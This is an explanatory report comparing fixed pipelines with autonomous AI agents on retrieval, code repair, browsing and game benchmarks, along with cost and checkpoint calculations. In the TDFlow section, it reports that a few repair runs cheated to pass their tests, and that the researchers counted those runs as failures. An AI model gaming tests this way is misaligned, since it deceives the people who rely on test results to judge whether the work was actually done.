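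The table shows the results for three of the four dimensions tested. The F1 score for the decision to search combines the share of necessary searches that a system made with the share of its searches that were necessary. The other scores measure how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. All the scores are out of 100.

| Decision | Documents | Basic pipeline | Enhanced pipeline | Agent |
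|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search | Finance | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| | Grammar forum | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| | Fact-checking | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query | Finance | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| | Grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| | Fact-checking | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| | General questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| How to improve the results | Finance | 45.0 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
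| | Grammar forum | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.4 |

The agent was slightly better than the router at deciding when to search in finance and grammar, where it is easy to tell which questions belong to the subject. In fact-checking, it did worse than a system that always searches, because it looked up only 49 per cent of the claims it should have checked. Tang and colleagues note that models are bad at predicting what they can answer correctly from memory, which may be why this agent so often didn't search.

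Wording the query accounted for most of the agent's gain in finding documents. Across the four collections, the agent's wording raised the average score from 50.3 to 55.6. A fixed rewriter, which always rewrites the query in the same way, raised it to 52.8, capturing 47 per cent of that gain. The share was 88 per cent in fact-checking but only about 3 per cent on general questions, which come in many forms. In finance and grammar, both kinds of rewriting did slightly worse than the user's own words.

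Letting the agent search again added almost nothing. It searched again in only 10 per cent of cases, and 53 per cent of the documents it then found were ones it had already retrieved. Its scores were within 0.2 points of those in the wording test. The fixed reranker improved results on these two collections more than any of the agent's choices did, and Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding one to agents. They didn't test repeated search on the two larger collections, where wording had helped most, because the agent would have needed more than a week for each.

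The fourth dimension was model size. Answers from the enhanced pipeline and the agent improved at about the same rate as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker because another language model graded the answers. On a sample of answers about grammar, that model agreed with human graders only 65 per cent of the time.

On average the agent read 3.3 times as many tokens as the enhanced pipeline, wrote 1.9 times as many and took 1.5 times as long. For a system that mostly answers questions about a single subject, that is a lot of extra tokens and time for three more points of accuracy in deciding when to search.

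### One large search or several small ones

A designer could spend the same money on a larger fixed search. *Fishing for Answers* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 questions about more than 40,000 government documents, a collection much like the town's archive. The basic pipeline gave the model the five passages that best matched the question. The larger search added passages until it reached a token limit, and a rule removed those about the wrong year or place. The agent retrieved five passages at a time and could search for up to five rounds. All the designs used the same model, Qwen3-32B.

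| Design | Easy to search for | Hard to search for | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pipeline | 89.0 | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Larger fixed search, no filter | 90.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Larger fixed search with filter | 92.5 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Simple agent | 86.3 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| Improved agent | 91.3 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The larger fixed search captured 111 per cent of the improved agent's gain. The one-point difference between them is probably noise, because the basic pipeline scored 81 in this test but 75 to 77 with the same model in another of the paper's tests. Some of the fixed search's success also came from its designers knowing that years and places mattered in these documents. Without their filter, it captured 72 per cent of the gain.

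The simple agent did worse than the basic pipeline on easy questions because its queries drifted away from what the user had asked. For example, one person asked whether they could still recover housing fund contributions from a company they had left three years earlier, but the agent searched instead for the rules on withdrawing money from the fund. When Lin and colleagues ran the user's own question alongside the agent's first query, the average score rose by 4 points.

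The agent also stopped too soon when it already had a lot to read. The researchers gave it passages that contained only part of an answer, padded with irrelevant text. It searched again 95 per cent of the time when given 3,000 tokens, but only 25 per cent of the time when given 12,000. Letting it delete irrelevant passages added another 2.5 points. Even then it averaged only 1.6 searches per question, so most questions probably needed no second search.

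The agent performed worse when it started with the larger search. With the deletion tool, it deleted useful passages along with the irrelevant ones, and without the tool it seldom searched again.

A larger search helps only if the missing passage resembles the question. Even with a limit of 50 passages, it might miss the 1991 repeal in the town's archive, because the repeal doesn't mention Mill Street.

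### Software repair from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

In software repair, agents initially performed much worse than fixed pipelines. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified up to June 2026. With GPT-4o, the Agentless pipeline solved 38.8 per cent of the tasks (194 of 500), while SWE-agent solved 23.2 per cent (116).

| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
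|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 33.6%, later 49.0% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 73.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 82.6% |

The program in the last column, mini-SWE-agent, is an agent loop of about 100 lines of Python that leaves nearly every decision to the model. With GPT-5.5 it solved more than twice as many tasks as the best GPT-4o system.

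Agentless appears in the table only with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, a rival model from around early 2025 with which it solved 42.0 per cent. The results therefore don't show what a fixed pipeline would achieve with GPT-5.5, or whether full autonomy now adds more than 40 points. Guo and colleagues also warn that the entries differ in how long the models could reason and how often they could retry. The safest comparisons are within a row. The pipeline leads in the only two rows that include one, although by just 1.8 points once SWE-agent had better tools and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

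### Comparisons with the same model in both arms

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) ran several repair systems with GPT-4.1 on 300 SWE-bench tasks. They gave every system the normally hidden tests, as if a programmer had already written them.

| System | Who decides the order of steps | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The model | 47.8% | $1.32 |
| SWE-agent | The model | 49.0% | $0.89 |
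| Agentless | The designer | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| TDFlow | The designer, with agents inside the stages | 88.8% | $1.51 |

TDFlow divides the work between agents with narrow jobs. The first reads the program's files and proposes a patch, but it can't edit files or run anything. TDFlow then runs the tests, and a separate agent investigates each failure with a debugger and writes a report. The first agent reads the reports and proposes a new patch. Each agent chooses its steps within its stage, but none can change the order of the stages.

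The share of the benefit captured is meaningless here because full autonomy did worse than the fixed pipeline, which makes the denominator negative. Han and colleagues designed TDFlow specifically for this kind of task and ran its competitors at their default settings, which probably widened its lead. They suggest that Agentless did well because it could check up to 40 patches against the real tests, which gave it a nearly perfect verifier.

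The tests seem to matter more than the order of the steps. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 writing the patches, TDFlow solved 94.3 per cent of the tasks when people wrote the tests, and between 68 and 70 per cent when another model wrote them. It solved 93.3 per cent of the tasks where the model-written tests were all valid. Han and colleagues also read all 800 runs that used human-written tests, found seven in which the system had cheated to pass, and counted those as failures.

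In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) found that agents had a clear advantage in repairing analysis code. They planted errors in copies of working code from five published analyses, producing 130 broken versions, and counted a repair only if the code reproduced the original results. Both arms used Qwen3-Coder.

In the fixed workflow, the model received the broken script, the error log, the published paper and the supporting scripts, and returned a corrected script. The software ran it and sent back any new errors, for up to five rounds. For comparison, two ready-made coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, had 20 minutes to inspect the files, edit them and rerun the analysis.

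| Errors | Fixed workflow | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Moderate, such as a missing variable | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as a missing function | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents' lead was largest on the simplest errors and smallest on the hardest, whereas Gwern expected the gap between agents and tools to grow with difficulty. This is probably because correcting a wrong file path only requires listing the folder's contents, which the fixed workflow couldn't do. A designer could close part of the gap by adding a list of files to every prompt, without giving the model any more choice.

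The budgets weren't equal either, since five rounds may take much less computation than 20 minutes of an agent's work. The harness also made a large difference. With the same model, Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points, almost as much as OpenCode's 15-point lead over the fixed workflow on structural errors. The study is therefore good evidence that access to the files helps, but weaker evidence that choosing the order of steps does.

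### Kimi-Dev and training on pipeline steps

A pipeline can also serve as training for an agent. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the separate steps of an Agentless-style pipeline. It learned to find the right files, write patches and write tests. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for patches that passed real tests and for tests that detected real bugs. Kimi-Dev solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when run as a pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests per task.

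The researchers then trained the model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, and let it choose its own steps. With one attempt per task, it solved 48.6 per cent of the tasks. The pipeline had solved 48.0 per cent when limited to one patch and one test per task, so the two designs were practically equal. The pipeline's 12-point lead came entirely from choosing among several patches for each task.

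For 73.8 per cent of the tasks, at least one of the pipeline's 30 patches was correct, so the pipeline lost more than 13 percentage points by choosing the wrong patch. The agent reached 74.0 per cent by the same measure with only ten attempts. Fewer attempts don't necessarily mean less computation, because each one could take up to 100 turns.

Training on pipeline steps greatly reduced the data needed to turn the model into an agent. Kimi-Dev needed about 8 million tokens of agent recordings to match the best result that the base model, without that training, reached with about 400 million, a 48-fold reduction. It still needed some recordings, because with none it was a worse agent than an earlier version that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's format.

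They also estimated how much the agent gained by testing and revising its work. Another model marked the point in each attempt where the agent had finished its first fix but hadn't yet rerun its tests.

| Correct in 1,500 attempts | First fix | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with agent training | 484 | 578 |
| Kimi-Dev with agent training | 605 | 718 |

Kimi-Dev would have reached 84 per cent of its final number of successes if it had stopped at its first fix. Everything the agent did afterwards, including writing more tests and correcting its mistakes, added 113 successes. Pipeline training added 121 correct first fixes but increased the gain from later revision by only 19. The agent had already explored the code freely and tried to reproduce the bug before writing its first fix, so the 84 per cent doesn't measure what a pipeline would capture. The result still suggests that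 allowing free exploration but only one patch would keep most of the benefit, at least for a model like this one.

### A script against an agent on a medical portal

Some tasks are so regular that a fixed pipeline can do them without a language model. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated a doctor's routine of downloading mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. They compared an ordinary script that clicked through the pages in a set order with an agent that used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, to decide what to click. Both programs processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

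| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | 3.0 cents | 18.7 cents |
| Correct decisions about what to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Required reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |

The agent took about 13 times as long, cost 6.2 times as much and was slightly less accurate. It was also less consistent, missing five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. A stronger model might have made fewer mistakes, but this agent already relied on fixed code for the most delicate steps, such as filtering and saving the reports.

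The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the study didn't test the agent's main expected advantage, that it might cope with a redesign that would break the script. The costs also leave out the programmers' time. The agent costs 15.7 cents more per report, so a $100 script repair equals the agent's extra cost for about 640 reports. A clinic that downloads 70 reports a week would save money with the agent only if website changes made such a repair necessary more often than about once every nine weeks.

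### Why agents moved ahead in software repair

Stronger models account for much of the rise in agents' scores. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent raised the success rate from 52.8 to 82.0 per cent. Stronger models also help pipelines. In results listed by Yang and colleagues, Agentless-style systems solved 49.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 57.6 per cent with the May version. A better model can even matter more than a better workflow. In the reproducibility study, the fixed workflow repaired 73.5 per cent of the structural errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than OpenCode did with Qwen3-Coder.

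Training inside agent loops is a more specific explanation, because it should help agents more than pipelines. Guo and colleagues describe a general move towards training models in interactive environments, so that planning, tool use and recovery from errors become part of the model. Kimi-Dev shows that even a model with strong repair skills needed some training as an agent. How much such training contributed to the 82 per cent is unknown, because none of these comparisons includes two versions of a leading model that differ only in this training.

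Better tools helped at first. SWE-agent's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 33.6 to 49.0 per cent after its developers improved the tools, although the later run also used a newer version of the model. The benefit has since shrunk, so newer models apparently depend less on the harness. SWE-agent, which has more tools than the minimal loop, scored 10.4 points higher than it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands, which also has a rich set of tools, led the minimal loop by only 0.8 points, or by 3.2 if the minimal loop used a medium reasoning setting.

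Extra computation explains less of the differences. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning from medium to extended added 2.4 points in the minimal loop. In Han and colleagues' comparison, Agentless cost the least and still beat both agents, and Kimi-Dev's best result came from a pipeline that made 40 attempts. Computation may still account for some of the differences, because none of these studies matched budgets in the way needed to estimate fairly how much of the benefit a small amount of choice captures.

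The best available test with a newer model compares separate results for GPT-5. TDFlow, which runs its stages in a fixed order, solved 68 to 70 per cent of SWE-bench Verified without human-written tests. The minimal loop solved 65.0 per cent with medium reasoning, and OpenHands solved 71.8 per cent with a model from the GPT-5 family. The settings differ, and TDFlow used Claude Sonnet 4 to write its tests, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, there is no sign in these results that fixing the order of the stages greatly lowers the solve rate when the model can explore freely within each one. Repeating the comparison with GPT-5.5 at equal cost would show whether that remains true.

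## Long tasks in which each step depends on the last

In software repair, an agent can read the whole program before changing anything. In other long tasks, the result of each step determines what the next should be, so nobody can plan the whole sequence in advance. A small amount of choice may capture almost none of the benefit of full autonomy in these tasks.

### Ten steps with four options each

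Suppose the town's assistant can answer a question only by following a trail of ten documents. It starts with a list of four documents, and the one that continues the trail lists four more, and so on. Only one of the 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible trails is correct.

An assistant that must pick a complete trail at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it can submit 16 different trails to a perfect verifier, it succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. If it can instead tell whether each document belongs to the trail as soon as it opens it, it needs at most four tries per step, for a total of at most 40 and an average of 25.

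We can count choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. Picking one of four documents is 2 bits, so ten such picks are 20 bits. Picking one of 16 finished trails is 4 bits, however long the trails are, so choosing from four options ten times involves five times as much choice as choosing from 16 once. The robot that picked from 32 proposed movements at 40 points in an attempt had 200 bits of choice.

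Most of the benefit here comes from combining choice with feedback. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so finding one trail among a million takes at least 20 answers on average. Checking each document gives ten times as many answers as checking only finished trails, which are ten documents long.

Feedback on only some of the steps also helps little. With feedback on the first five steps and blind guesses for the rest, the assistant succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. With feedback on nine steps it succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and feedback on the tenth adds the remaining 75 percentage points. As in the pointer-following problem, the last adaptive decision can add more to the success rate than all the earlier ones together.

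### Late feedback, wrong feedback and good guesses

If feedback comes less often, the assistant has to search through whole stretches of the trail at a time.

| Feedback after every | Tries needed at most | Tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 40 | 25 |
| 2 steps | 80 | 43 |
| 5 steps | 2,048 | 1,025 |
| 10 steps | 1,048,576 | 524,000 |

A short delay in feedback does little harm, but a long one makes the task practically impossible. With no feedback, even on finished trails, 16 attempts are no better than one because the assistant can't tell which to submit.

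Unreliable feedback also makes the assistant less likely to complete the trail. Suppose each check is right 90 per cent of the time, and the assistant follows the first document that seems to fit and never turns back. It then picks correctly at about 83 per cent of steps and completes the trail only 16 per cent of the time. If the checks err independently, taking the majority of three raises the completion rate to 64 per cent, and taking the majority of five raises it to 88 per cent.

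All this assumes that the assistant guesses at random. A good model often guesses right the first time, so it needs less feedback along the way. The next table compares step-by-step feedback that always succeeds with best-of-16 on complete trails using a perfect verifier.

| First guess right at each step | One complete attempt | Best of 16 | Share captured by best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 0.0001% | 0.0015% | 0.001% |
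| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The same narrow choice captures almost none of the benefit of full autonomy with a weak model and almost all of it with a strong one, but it stops being enough when the task gets longer. On a trail of 50 documents, the model that guesses right 90 per cent of the time at each step would have only an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

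### Games with unknown rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what these actions do or how to win, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. When every action is available, the player has 4,102 options per turn, or about 12 bits.

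The foundation tried to exclude levels that a player could win by luck. Random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but the opening levels are deliberately easy, and random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts. A fixed plan works for someone who already knows the game. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Official scores therefore come from private games, where a system's designer can't supply the answers.

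The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is calculated by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. The official tests stop a system at about five times the person's number of actions. A low score may therefore mean that a system completed levels inefficiently or didn't complete them.

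At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels.

The harness caused part of the difficulty. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

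By autumn, the best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 when run with an adapter that manages memory as the model's developer intended. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and Faisal (2026) reports most of the later ones in *ARC Prize 2026*.

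| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but lists the adapter scores for the other three models.

The model chooses every action in both harnesses, so the gap of 16 to 48 points comes from what it can remember. A poor record of earlier results limits how good an adaptive decision can be. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at the highest. The standard harness also has the model decide which notes to keep, and this extra choice may have been a disadvantage. The comparison can't prove that, because the adapter also preserves reasoning that never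 appears in the notes.

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It learned the rules from less experience than most people need, so its success didn't depend on trying large numbers of moves.

These scores don't show how much of the benefit a small amount of choice captures, because no run limited how often the model could choose. Frieder's competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), comes closest. It used an open model that tested its guesses about the rules in short batches of actions and recorded in files which guesses had held up. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, so a system can do well without making a new decision after every action. A designer could directly measure the loss from choosing less often by making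 a model commit to one, five or ten actions at a time.

### Browsing the web with a limited number of calls

Web research often has the same structure, with one page supplying the name to search for next. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that need persistent searching. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3 per cent of them from memory and 12.6 per cent when it could search and open pages in a plain agent loop. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for such work, had scored 51.5 per cent.

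Those models are now outdated, but a newer test shows a similar gap. On *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), which adds images to the task, GPT-5.2 answered 6.0 per cent of questions correctly without tools. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a version that reasons for longer, answered 39.1 per cent correctly with tools, and people with a browser answered 68.0 per cent correctly. Some of the difference between the two models may come from the longer reasoning.

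Liu and colleagues also limited how often Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each of its two tools. The model scored 10.3 per cent with a limit of 10 calls per tool, 10.5 per cent with 30 and 12.6 per cent with 100. The share of the capability benefit captured with a limit of 10 depends on which system represents full autonomy.

| System used as full autonomy | Score | Share captured by the plain agent with 10 calls per tool |
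|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 100 calls per tool | 12.6% | 63% |
| The same agent, told how many calls remain | 14.6% | 48% |
| BATS, an agent that also plans and checks its answers | 24.6% | 22% |
| Deep Research (a different, trained model) | 51.5% | 9% |

The 63 per cent overstates the share because the plain agent hardly used its larger allowance, making about 16 calls on average out of a total of 200 before it settled on an answer or gave up. The scores also varied by about 1.2 points between runs, which by itself could put that share anywhere from 53 to 78 per cent. The 9 per cent understates the share because the comparison includes the benefit of a different model and special training. BATS used the same model as the plain agent, so 22 per cent is probably the most useful figure, although BATS also had a larger budget.

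A limit does less harm when the agent knows about it. Liu and colleagues added a short message after each tool call showing how many calls remained. With 10 calls per tool, this raised the score from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent, about what the agent scored with 100 calls per tool when it didn't get the message.

Other experiments often find little benefit beyond about ten calls. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks involving text and images, success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 calls but hardly changed at 15. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing questions about Korea, doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Most of the remaining failures had causes that more searching didn't fix, such as misreading the evidence.

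Extra calls can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without improving its answers much. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) repeated runs in which an agent had searched its stored memory exactly twice, this time allowing up to six steps. With the small model Qwen3-8B, more than a third of all runs then went over the study's budget for memory calls, but overall success rose by only 1.71 points.

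Ten calls are too few for some tasks. *BrowseMaster* (2025) found that accuracy on BrowseComp kept rising with the number of searches, and that answering hard questions with fewer than ten was often impractical. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, compared limits from 10 to 150 steps. The larger limit raised overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the system. Camera tasks gained 51.3 points on average, while tasks with jointed objects changed by −3.0 to +6.1 points, so a single limit would be too low for some tasks and higher than necessary for others.

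SceneActBench estimated the effect of smaller step limits by scoring longer runs at earlier points. This probably makes small limits look worse than they are, because an agent told it had only ten steps could have planned for them.

Ten calls can still involve a lot of choice. If each call is a free-text query of five words drawn from 10,000 common words, the ten queries amount to about 660 bits, although most of the possible word combinations are useless.

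### Success by the number of steps

Limiting an agent's calls shows how much it gains from more steps. A related question is how long a task can be before the agent becomes unreliable. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of agents working on tasks from a collection of 43 benchmarks. They used an automatic procedure to group clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as switching between colour themes, and defined a task's complexity as the number of these steps.

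They then calculated the success rate at each level of complexity. They defined an agent's "autonomy level" as the highest complexity at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold, such as 80 per cent. Despite its name, this level measures capability.

Even in software engineering, one of the fields where agents did best, their success rate fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Most other fields had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so the data can't show how agents would do on longer tasks there. Wang and colleagues recommend splitting tasks above an agent's level into simpler parts.

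The measure counts steps in recordings of what agents did. An agent that gets lost may add steps, which would make the tasks it fails look more complex than they are. Grouping repeated actions reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Success would fall with length in any case, because each step adds another chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes four steps 81 per cent of the time and five steps 77 per cent, so the longest task it can complete at least 80 per cent of the time has four steps. At 99 per cent per step, the longest has 22. Cutting the error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent therefore makes the longest reliable task more than five times as long.

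### Checkpoints and the danger of long runs

The same calculation is an argument against giving an agent complete control of a long task. Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake that later steps may build on. A designer can limit the damage by checking the work at set points. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each right 95 per cent of the time, and a perfect test is available.

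| Plan | Success | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 36% | 20 |
| Test at the end, one retry of the whole task | 59% | 33 |
| Test after every five steps, one retry of each part | 81% | 23 |

With the checkpoints, the agent still chooses freely within each part but can't continue from a part that failed its test. This works better than repeating the whole task and takes fewer steps, because a mistake ruins at most five steps of work. The advantage shrinks if the agent repeats the mistake on its second attempt.

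BATS provides some experimental evidence that a little imposed structure can help an agent that otherwise chooses its own searches, even without an exact verifier. It has the agent plan, search, propose an answer and check that answer against every condition in the question. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check scored 18.7 per cent on BrowseComp. The score fell to 15.4 per cent without the check, 17.0 without the planning and 14.6 without either. The effect was less consistent on a smaller set of 200 questions, where removing the check lowered the score by only 1 point.

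There is also some direct evidence that longer runs can lower performance. *UltraHorizon* (2025) gave the model GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps to discover hidden rules in three simulated environments. In one, its average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In another, it scored highest with only 25 steps. The paper attributes the decline to the agent accumulating more information than it could make sense of. Each average comes from only 32 runs of a 2025 model, so the small drop in the first environment could be chance. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that better memory can prevent much of this kind of failure.

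In K-BrowseComp, failed runs also tended to be longer. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. The extra searches may not have caused the failures, since harder questions take more searching and are also more likely to be answered wrongly. Still, it is sensible to place a checkpoint where a run nears its usual length without a result.

A checkpoint needs something to test. In the archive, the assistant can check whether each document belongs to the trail. In an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, the designer doesn't know which moves count as progress, and the only certain sign of success is completing a level. Until then, the agent has to judge for itself whether its plan is working.

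## Deciding how much choice to grant

The value of each kind of choice varies so much between tasks that a designer has to measure it for each task. One way to do this is to start with no choice and allow the system to make one more decision at a time.

1. List every decision in the task, including ones that hardly look like decisions, such as how many documents to read.
2. Fix them all in advance, which gives a fixed pipeline.
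3. Release one decision to the system, run the test questions, and fix it again before trying the next.
4. For each release, measure the gain in success, the extra cost and the change in how often the system does harm.
5. Keep the release with the largest net benefit, and retest the others with that one in place.
6. Stop when the next release would add less than it costs.
7. Repeat the tests when the model changes.

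The designer doesn't need to know the share of the benefit captured for this, because each step only compares one release with the current system. Testing full autonomy at the start, in a copy of the system where it can do no damage, is still worthwhile because it shows how much there is to gain.

### Pricing the archive assistant's choices

Suppose a correct answer saves the town $2 of a clerk's time. The harm to avoid is showing a resident private details, such as a complaint about a neighbour, from a closed file that someone scanned into the archive by mistake. The test results in the table are invented, and each row allows one more choice than the row above.

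| Choice granted | Correct answers | Cost per question | Disclosures per 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3 cents | 2 |
| Its own queries | 80% | 6 cents | 10 |
| When to stop | 83% | 5 cents | 10 |
| Which tools to use | 87% | 8 cents | 50 |
| The whole task | 90% | 11 cents | 200 |

Disclosures increase because an assistant with more choice reaches more of the archive. For instance, the tool for reading scanned maps can also open scanned letters that the text search misses.

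The net value of a question is 200 cents times the success rate, minus the running cost, minus the disclosure rate times the cost of a disclosure. If each disclosure costs the town $100, control of the whole task has a net value of 180 − 11 − 20 = 149 cents per question. The next table repeats this calculation for other disclosure costs.

| Choice granted | $10 per disclosure | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
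|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 95 | **77** |
| Its own queries | 154 | 153 | 144 | 54 |
| When to stop | 161 | 160 | **151** | 61 |
| Which tools to use | 166 | **161** | 116 | −334 |
| The whole task | **167** | 149 | −31 | −1,831 |

Full autonomy is best if a disclosure costs less than $20. Between $20 and $125, the assistant should choose its tools but not control the whole task. Between $125 and $8,000, it should choose only its queries and when to stop. Above $8,000 it should have no choice, and above $48,500 the town is better off without an assistant.

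The success rates are fairly easy to measure, but the disclosure rates are not. If the assistant disclosed nothing in 400 test questions, its true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 750 per 100,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), nearly four times the highest rate in the table. Ruling out a rate above 50 per 100,000 would take about 6,000 questions without a disclosure. A designer can avoid most of that work by planting closed files in a test archive, asking questions that lead to them, and measuring how often the assistant reveals what it finds. Multiplying that fraction by the fraction of real questions that lead to closed files gives an estimate of the disclosure rate.

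### Decisions that only help together

"Its own queries" covers two decisions, whether to search again and how to reword the query after reading the results. If the town's assistant can search again but not change the words, it gets the same five documents. If it can reword the query but not search again, it can't use the new wording. Granting either choice alone adds nothing, while granting both adds 30 points. A designer who followed the procedure exactly would test each choice separately, reject both, and stop at a fixed pipeline.

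Working backwards from full autonomy would reveal the pair, because fixing either decision would lose the 30 points. But if the text search and the catalogue of minutes usually lead to the same by-law, taking away either one does little harm, and the designer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing in both directions catches both mistakes. With five decisions, this takes 12 versions of the system, including the two extremes, compared with 32 for every combination. With ten, it takes 22 instead of 1,024.

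*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on each step. Most of these are instructions rather than choices, but they interact in the same way. On questions that require facts from several articles, a small model averaged 23.3 out of 100 with tools alone and 17.7 with all five additions. On school arithmetic, the share of correct answers was 22 per cent with tools alone, 24 per cent with all five additions, and 43 per cent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection.

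In just over half of 325 comparisons, adding a component helped more when the system already had more of the other components. Where this effect was largest, the component usually did harm in the smaller combination and helped in the larger one. Liu therefore considers it unreliable to add the best remaining component at each step. Yet a formula that ignored interactions explained 92 per cent of the differences between combinations, and predicted untried combinations better than one that included interactions between pairs of components. The simpler formula did well partly because tool use mattered far more than any other component. Testing decisions one at a time will usually find the most important one but may miss the best combination.

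Testing a well-chosen half of the combinations is a way to look for pairs with fewer tests. For four decisions, one such half is no releases, all four, and each of the six possible pairs, or eight versions instead of 16. A strong pair stands out immediately, though a few more tests may be needed to tell whether both members matter. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind for four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Two of the additions ran the same validity check, one when the agent chose to and the other, which was compulsory, whenever it tried to finish. The compulsory check helped most on simulators where the agent tended to leave out whole files, and reference material helped most where it chose wrong values.

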